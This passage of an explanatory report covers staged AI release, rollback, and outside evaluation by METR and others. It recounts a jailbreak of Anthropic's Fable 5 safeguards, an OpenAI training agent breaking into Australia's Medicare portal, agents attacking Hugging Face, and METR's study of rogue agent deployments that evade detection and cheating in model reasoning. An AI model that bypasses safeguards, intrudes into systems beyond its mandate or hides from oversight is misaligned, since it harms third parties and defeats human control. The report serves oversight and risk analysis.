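| Action | Status | Can the company reverse it? | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
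| Read invoices and purchase orders | Permitted | Nothing to reverse | None |
| Pay an approved supplier up to €2,000 | Permitted | Only if the supplier returns the money | Software checks the limit |
| Pay an approved supplier €2,000 to €5,000 | Conditional | Only if the supplier returns the money | A clerk, before payment |
| Add a supplier or change a bank account | Prohibited | Not applicable | None possible |

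The company starts with tight settings and loosens them at "promotion gates", after writing down in advance what evidence each gate requires. For example, it might let the agent make payments of up to €3,000 on its own after 5,000 payments without an error. A named risk owner has to approve the change.

When one agent calls another, the second agent can use only the permissions that both hold. If a scheduling assistant without permission to make payments calls the invoice agent, the invoice agent cannot pay anything on that call. Without this rule, an agent could get around its own limits by calling one with more permissions.

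Human approval can fail when it is required too often. A clerk who had to approve all 3,000 invoices a month would see about 150 per working day, which would take seven and a half hours at three minutes each. The clerk would probably soon stop reading them. The World Economic Forum recommends reserving human review for consequential events, rotating the approvers and testing them on cases with known answers. The invoice company could add ten forged invoices to the queue each month and count how many the clerk catches.

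The playbook leaves the company to choose every number. It draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners and has no data on whether organisations that use the profile have fewer failures. The profile is also an internal document, so a supplier the agent wrongly refused to pay cannot see what the agent was allowed to do.

### One model, two products

Anthropic limited both who could use its Mythos models and what the models could do. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

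On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

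Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic disclosed this and judged the safeguards robust enough for general release. It did not say what result would have led it to judge them too weak, so readers could not tell how much AISI's progress had counted against the launch.

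Anthropic also staged access to manage demand rather than to improve safety. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions until 22 June and then charge for use until it had more computing capacity. A stage like this becomes a safety stage only if what people learn during it can stop the next stage.

### Who stopped Fable 5, and why

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had ordered it to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality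 in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

The reason for the restrictions is less clear. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, though Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. But Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), read the same letter as giving a reason, which was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

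Anthropic attributes the timing to a report from Amazon. Researchers there had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat the test.

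The two explanations are compatible, since a bypass matters more if a foreign military might use it. The bypass seems to have been the immediate trigger, because foreign users got Fable 5 back after Anthropic had dealt with the bypass.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. DW, citing Lutnick's letter, reports that Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

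| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Open to everyone, with safeguards | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US government approves access for named organisations |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls after 18 days | Same |
| 1 July | Open to everyone, with a stricter classifier | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

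Access to the version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government knew who would use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick approved "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

This withdrawal was hard for outsiders to judge. The Commerce Department had published no rule on which kind of bypass would stop a release. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The reinstatement was hardly clearer. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence again "should circumstances change", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

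Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. But a score has no effect until someone decides what action should follow from it, and the scale does not address the fear that a foreign military might get access.

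The suspension also showed that a developer can withdraw access only from groups it can identify. If it expects to exclude some users one day, it has to verify who its users are beforehand, which means they all lose some privacy.

### How much a clean stage proves

Suppose a developer gives an agent to 1,000 users, who each run 20 tasks a day for 14 days, and nobody sees a serious failure in those 280,000 tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious failures is about 1 in 93,000, provided that someone would have noticed every one. If people would notice only half of them, the bound rises to about 1 in 47,000.

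The developer then opens the agent to 100 times the traffic, or two million tasks a day. The first bound still allows about 21 serious failures a day, and the second about 43.

A larger trial would not help if the next stage grew in proportion. Let the first stage handle *T* tasks a day for *d* days, let people notice a share *r* of failures, and let traffic grow by a factor *g*. The bound on the failure rate is 3/(*rTd*), and the next stage runs *gT* tasks a day. Multiplying the two gives the number of failures a day that the clean record cannot rule out:

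*gT* × 3/(*rTd*) = 3*g*/(*rd*)

*T* cancels, leaving only the growth factor, the length of the stage and the share of failures noticed. With every failure noticed (*r* = 1), the formula gives:

| Growth in traffic | After 14 clean days | After 30 clean days | After 90 clean days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.4 a day | 0.2 a day | 0.07 a day |
| 10 times | 2.1 a day | 1 a day | 0.3 a day |
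| 100 times | 21 a day | 10 a day | 3.3 a day |

"Two weeks without a serious failure" is therefore an incomplete criterion. The developer should first decide how often it could tolerate a serious failure in the next stage, then choose the growth factor and the length of the current stage to match. If it could tolerate one a week, it would need 42 days without one before doubling the traffic and 210 before a tenfold increase. Few companies will wait that long. The others have to make each failure less harmful, for example by capping the agent's spending or giving users time to undo its actions.

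The developer also has to measure *r*. It can plant 100 known failures in the logs and count how many its monitors and staff report. Without measuring *r*, it can't rule out that complaints are absent only because nobody looked for failures.

Even then the bound is optimistic, because one person's tasks resemble each other. Each user here contributes 280 tasks. If the correlation between outcomes for the same user is just 0.01, the standard survey correction makes the 280,000 tasks equivalent to about 74,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 25,000. Volunteers may also be more careful than later customers, and fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that only 1,000 people use.

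### Changes that call for new tests

After release, the developer or customer has to watch for changes that make old test results obsolete. The World Economic Forum's profile requires a new authorisation when the agent's scope, tools, authority or setting changes, and after incidents or drift in its behaviour. For the invoice agent, the company could decide in advance which tests each change requires:

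| Change | Example | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | The agent can now send email | Hidden instructions in incoming messages, and whether the agent sends confidential data out |
| Wider permission | The payment cap rises from €5,000 to €50,000 | The payment controls, and whether the company can bear a loss ten times as large |
| Changed harness | The new version condenses long conversations | The whole behavioural test, including long sessions |
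| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Every test, including those of the safeguards |
| Changed safeguard | A stricter classifier | How many attacks get through, and how much ordinary work it blocks |

The model's provider may make these changes instead of the company. Fable 5 handed some requests to Opus 4.8, so a business that built an agent on Fable 5 needed tests of both models. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, that business had to stop the agent or switch models overnight, and switching was safe only if it had already tested a substitute.

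An incident involving one agent is a reason to check others. Many agents in a company may share a model, so a weakness in that model can affect them all at once.

Much of the evidence comes from monitoring. Logs should let an investigator reconstruct which tools the agent used, who approved each consequential action and what happened next. The company should also rerun its original tests at fixed intervals, because users and their work change even if the software does not. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. It logs any human access to this data and does not use the data for training.

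### Rollback

Withdrawing an agent is more than switching off a model, because the agent may have left tasks half finished and its credentials may still work. A company could proceed as follows:

1. Stop new tasks and pause those under way.
2. Revoke the agent's passwords and tokens, so that no copy can continue.
3. Restore the last approved combination of model, harness and permissions, or give the work back to people.
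4. Search the logs for every task that the same fault could have affected, going back to the change that introduced it.
5. Reverse what can still be reversed, and tell the people affected.

The World Economic Forum wants companies to test pausing, revoking access and rolling back before an agent goes live. A test would show, for example, that the token for the payment system belongs to a department with no staff at night.

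The person on call should be able to narrow the agent's access alone, but widening it again should require the risk owner's approval. Restarting the agent by mistake can repeat the original harm, while pausing it by mistake usually means losing a few hours of work. This rule would be a poor one for an agent that keeps a hospital's supplies moving, because stopping it is dangerous. Such an agent needs a trained replacement on standby.

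The fourth step can be the most expensive. If the invoice agent handles 150 invoices a day and the company notices a fault after two days, staff have to check about 300 payments. If they notice after eight working weeks, they have to check 6,000, and some suppliers will already have spent the money.

### The Medicare portal and late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it almost 12 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

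OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the safeguards typical of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without a password. It then read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's defence minister said the portal holds aggregated statistics.

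| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
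| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, the earliest stage an agent goes through. An early stage should reveal faults while few people are exposed and there is still time to change what happens next. In this case, nearly six 14-day stages could have passed, each with an apparently clean record, before Australia heard anything.

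OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks after the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had noticed in June that an agent in training would break into a live website, it might have sealed its test environments before July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at least three weeks after its security team had recorded the Medicare breach and a week before it told Australia about it. Customers and outside researchers judged that launch without knowing about the breach.

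The 83 days consist of two delays with different remedies. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 days, until it found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", begun after the Hugging Face attack. The remedy for that delay is live monitoring. OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days to tell the victim. It is reasonable to do some checking before accusing anyone or admitting fault, but the Australian agency needed only the name of the server and the time of the breach to search its own logs.

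Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at a parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He promised that the company would report breaches immediately, follow up with regular updates, and review its agent tests back to November 2025.

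A developer should telephone a named contact about a serious breach and keep trying until someone confirms receipt, because an email may go unread. OpenAI's message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the message arrived. The government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion. Legal reporting deadlines can set an outer limit, but a victim whose server is still vulnerable needs to be told sooner.

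If failures can take 54 days to surface, as in this case, a developer on day 14 cannot yet count any of its 280,000 tasks as free of failures. It has to wait or detect failures faster. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would also have had no logs of the failure left to review by day 54. Anthropic has good reason not to keep customers' data for long, but its 30-day limit on that data makes quick detection more important.

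### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A developer can roll back a model only while it controls the computers that run it. Publishing the weights ends that control, as it did with GPT-2. The developer can still take down its download page or publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have or make them install the new one. It also has no control over copies made from stolen weights.

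Users can remove many safeguards once a model's weights are published. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, and much of the difference between them lies in classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside it. If Anthropic published the weights, users could run the model without the classifiers, so publishing Fable 5 would come close to giving everyone Mythos 5. Refusal training is harder to remove, but users can retrain the model to comply.

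The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". It recommends testing a model for the worst misuse before publishing it, including what the model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. It also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which it describes as the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards.

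A developer can still offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. Publishing the weights needs a stricter criterion than the other steps, because the developer cannot reverse it, whatever it learns afterward. Ordinary use of the hosted version is also weak evidence for deciding whether to publish, since it cannot show what people will do after removing the safeguards.

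Users benefit when a developer cannot withdraw a model. Researchers can study and adapt an open model without permission, and a hospital that runs one on its own servers would not have lost access on 12 June. These benefits make a good case for publishing a model if its worst plausible misuse is tolerable, but the case is poor if the developer is relying on being able to correct a mistake.

### Who takes the risk, and who has to wait

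Real use reveals faults that testers did not imagine. Bengio and colleagues suggest studying AI's effects on mental health through cautious, graduated release, "as in clinical trials". Many releases lack the safeguards of a drug trial, in which patients knowingly agree to take part and doctors can stop the trial. A company can ask its first 1,000 users for consent, but it cannot ask everyone whose website their agents might visit. For example, Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, never agreed to help test an OpenAI model.

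The early stages should therefore keep an agent's riskier actions to systems whose owners have agreed, even if the company learns less that way.

Restricting access protects people but distributes the benefits unequally. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview from April, while smaller companies defended themselves with weaker tools. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Losing access had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to the weaker Opus 4.8 in case a user wanted to build a weapon, so a cancer researcher outside the planned access programme could receive the weaker model's answer too.

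The case for restricting access is that a model's skill at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and persuade people to install it, so releasing the model to both on the same day favours the attackers. Restricting access gives defenders only a short head start. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so attackers may soon have similar abilities without anyone's permission.

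The strength of this defence depends on what the chosen partners do with their early access. Repairing a widely used browser protects people who will never have access to Mythos, but if partners repair only their own systems, the restriction has mostly given them an advantage over their competitors. A developer could require partners to report flaws in shared software, publish the conditions for joining, and end the restriction on a fixed date unless it gives reasons for extending it. Anthropic planned to let cybersecurity organisations apply for Mythos 5 through a more systematic process, which would at least give small companies a way to request access.

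## Checks by outside evaluators

Researchers who want to check a developer's claims have to ask it for access, as small companies do, and what they can confirm depends on how much the developer lets them see. Some test the finished product much as a customer would, while others get access to unreleased models or internal data, or work in the developer's office.

### What each kind of access can confirm

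| Access | A claim it can confirm | A claim it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished model | The public version resists a published set of attacks as often as the system card states | Staff are not using a more dangerous model internally |
| Internal models, with their reasoning visible | The strongest model shows no sign of failing tests on purpose | Staff use that model only within the limits described |
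| Internal data and staff interviews | Research has sped up by roughly the stated amount | The company handed over everything relevant |
| Work inside the company | Staff follow a rule from day to day | Anything in the areas the company keeps closed, or that the evaluators had no time to examine |

Outside evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 19 of them and did the other three without any company's involvement. Those three all cover DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

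A tester who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it failed a task deliberately or because it lacked the ability. The model's written reasoning can help. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning before release found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers matter because a developer could have trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. But they are the developer's own claims, and testers can hardly verify them by testing the model alone.

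To check claims about the company itself, evaluators need records and people who can explain them. Reviewers with the kind of access METR had for the 2025 pilot report on sabotage can recalculate a figure, though usually from records the company selected. An evaluator who works inside the company can also come across records that nobody thought to hand over, which makes it much easier to check a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors.

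### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It assessed companies rather than individual models and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a release is coming up, which suits risks from internal use.

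METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against detection and shutdown. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Less than two months after METR published its assessment, about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this was not quite the event METR had described, but it makes unauthorised cooperation between agents look less speculative.

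METR could publish the report without the companies' approval, and it considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR also disclosed several concessions that make the report a weaker check.

The most serious weakness of METR's pilot was that any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved non-public information for the report. If ten companies join such an assessment, three get bad results and two of those three leave, the public sees one bad result among eight companies instead of three among ten. Four of the largest developers stayed in the pilot to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left.

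The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It admits that the companies removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag every removal. Readers can reasonably accept the overall judgement, since METR stands by it, but they cannot tell how much supporting evidence is missing.

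METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have helped keep all four in the pilot, but the report is of little use to a customer choosing between two of them.

### The study of Anthropic's acceleration

METR studied a single company, Anthropic, in depth between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck might stop it. METR published the study on 5 November.

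METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, headcounts, volumes of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. According to the study, as quoted by thezvi, METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within a scope agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Two Anthropic researchers gathered data, did analysis and met METR frequently. Their knowledge probably prevented mistakes, but their involvement meant that METR relied on employees of the company it was assessing.

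METR estimated that Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, is now rising 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19, with a range of 15 to 28. The interval makes it hard to deny that scores sped up, but it includes rates well below and well above a doubling, which is Anthropic's disputed research threshold.

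An outsider with access only to the public models could have missed this. thezvi points out that those models' scores fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no other change of pace. METR was able to add three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express lists under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

METR was less certain about the overall pace of progress than about the benchmark trend. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the study, gives METR's reasons for doubt. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated the growth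 of real-world effects.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026. Part of the evidence came from interviews and informal Slack polls, in which staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as normal. That is close to Cotra's guess that doubling the pace of progress might require speeding up researchers tenfold. But METR's earlier trials had shown that people judge their own productivity poorly, so the match is weak support for METR's view.

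### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the study. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. Its findings did depend on it, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see roughly where the gaps are.

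METR wrote that "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". This reliance is a bigger problem because much of the redacted material allowed several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another competent team might have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

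Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping other developers go faster as reasons for the redactions. He also stressed that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. According to NDTV, McCandlish is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. A company would do better to have someone other than that officer decide on redactions, because evidence that could embarrass the officer may also be commercially sensitive.

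Outsiders can check redacted evidence without making it public. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator read it under the same secrecy and publish only whether that evaluator agreed with METR. Readers would then no longer depend on a single team's interpretation, though they still couldn't examine the evidence themselves.

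### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed in September that developers host outside evaluators in their offices, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Agreeing on terms took longer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

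On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to the company. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic told its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

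METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. When Anthropic made the announcement, it was at an early stage of work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and in talks with Hugging Face.

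Anthropic named four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. A review in the lowest tier does not meet the last condition, because Anthropic can stop its publication. SecureBio may still find errors, but readers should give less weight to a favourable review if they would never have seen an unfavourable one.

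By December, Anthropic had given one evaluator the access it promised, with the exceptions it had announced. But as of late November, METR's *Updates* included no report identified as the embedded team's work, and McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate from the embedded programme. Six weeks is a short time for a team to learn how a company works, so the lack of a report is not yet very significant. OpenAI, which had reached an agreement with four firms according to ITPro, had yet to fulfil much of its promise, including METR's assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

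### The earlier pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Reuters reports that OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and security restrictions.

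OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed in advance to this arrangement and to let OpenAI redact sensitive details. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told the two evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

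There are good reasons to keep an unpatched weakness out of a public summary. Most of them no longer apply once the developer has repaired the weakness, and the evaluators could publish a fuller account after testing the repair. None of these reasons justifies hiding that the developer made redactions.

The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so customers who read the launch documents did not know what the two researchers had found. The acceleration study appeared one week after METR finished its work, despite heavy redactions.

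| Evaluation | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report | No, but it could withdraw silently earlier | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, though METR did so only if highly relevant |
| OpenAI pilot | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
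| Acceleration study | Not the overall conclusions on risk | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Yes, and whether they were justified |

### Who pays and who opens the door

METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, so no developer can threaten to withhold a fee. But companies do give it free model access and tokens (usage they would normally charge for), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

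The companies influence evaluators more through access than through money. Nineteen of the 22 assessments on METR's list needed a developer's cooperation, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships had affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reviewer with no relationship to protect might well have done the same, so the silent exit and the unflagged redactions are stronger reasons for concern than these omissions.

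METR has also published findings unfavorable to a developer. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is one case, and a company under less public scrutiny might have reacted differently.

Developers also take a risk, and Reuters reports that they worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Using devices that stay on the premises, as in OpenAI's pilot, is a reasonable way to guard against theft without limiting what an evaluator may conclude or publish.

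### Six people in a large company

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. He expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and leave the rest unexamined.

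In OpenAI's pilot, two people found several new weaknesses in three weeks, which shows that a small team can be very good at finding faults. But if they had reported none, it would have been a mistake to conclude that none existed.

Anthropic's own search for breaches covered 141,000 evaluation runs. By a rough estimate, six people each working 1,600 hours a year would need almost two and a half years to read them all at ten minutes a run. They could read a random sample of 3,000 in about two weeks. If one run in 1,000 contained a breach, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if only three of the 141,000 runs contained a breach, that chance would be about 6 percent.

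A small team can check a claim about fairly common failures as long as it draws the sample itself from a complete log. To check for rare disasters, it has to search the logs with software and talk to employees who noticed something odd. Adding people helps with both, but even a team of 60 would learn little from 3,000 runs that the company picked.

### Minimum terms

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Those terms would fix several of the problems in the 2026 evaluations. A reader who wants to rely on an outside check could reasonably expect the following:

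1. Before work starts, the evaluator announces the company, the question and the planned dates. If the company withdraws, the evaluator can disclose it.
2. The evaluator chooses its own samples from a full list of models, logs and incidents, and publishes a description of every request that the company refused.
3. Employees can speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and the company promises not to punish them for it.
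4. The company cannot veto the report. It can redact only material in categories fixed beforehand, and the evaluator marks each redaction and states whether its conclusion depends on it.
5. If an important conclusion depends on redacted evidence, a second evaluator reads the full version and publishes whether it agrees.
6. The report appears within a fixed period, such as 30 days. A weakness that is still open can wait longer, but the evaluator discloses that it has held something back.
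7. The evaluator tests the repairs before anyone describes a fault as fixed.
8. Both sides disclose payments, free tokens and other benefits. Access lasts for a fixed term, so that the company cannot end it over an unwelcome finding.

The second evaluator will be the hardest to arrange, because few organisations have the necessary skills and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The company could reduce both problems by requiring a second reading only for findings that would change a release decision or show that a capability threshold had been crossed.

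Anthropic's arrangement with METR already meets much of the fourth term, but OpenAI's summer pilot fell short of both the fourth and the seventh. A developer could accept all eight terms and still choose a weak evaluator. Unless a law required an audit, it could also reject the terms and refuse access to all outside evaluators.

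## What the law requires and who can block a release

Some of the law on frontier AI is now in force, but most of it requires developers to produce documents. A government can have the power to demand documents, such as a safety framework or an incident report, to require a test run by officials or someone they approve, and to stop a release, either beforehand or after customers have the model. A government that can only demand documents may learn that a model is dangerous and have no legal way to keep it off the market.

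### What developers have to write down

The European Union, California and New York have the most detailed rules.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | For the main duties, developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million a year | Much the same group as in California |
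| Start | Duties since 2 August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Documents | A safety framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the market | A public safety framework, and a public report on each new model by the day of release | Largely the Californian pattern |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
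| Who reads them | The Commission's AI Office. The public may get a summary | The public. Incident and internal-use reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Internal use | Largely outside the Act if the model never reaches the market | A summary of the risks, normally every three months | Risk summaries, as in California |
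| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Companies can choose to sign the Code of Practice and use it to show that they meet the Act; those that don't sign have to show this another way. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

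For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the company takes in about every 13 minutes. A large developer could pay that and carry on, though the fine can still hurt if there are many violations or if the publicity drives away customers.

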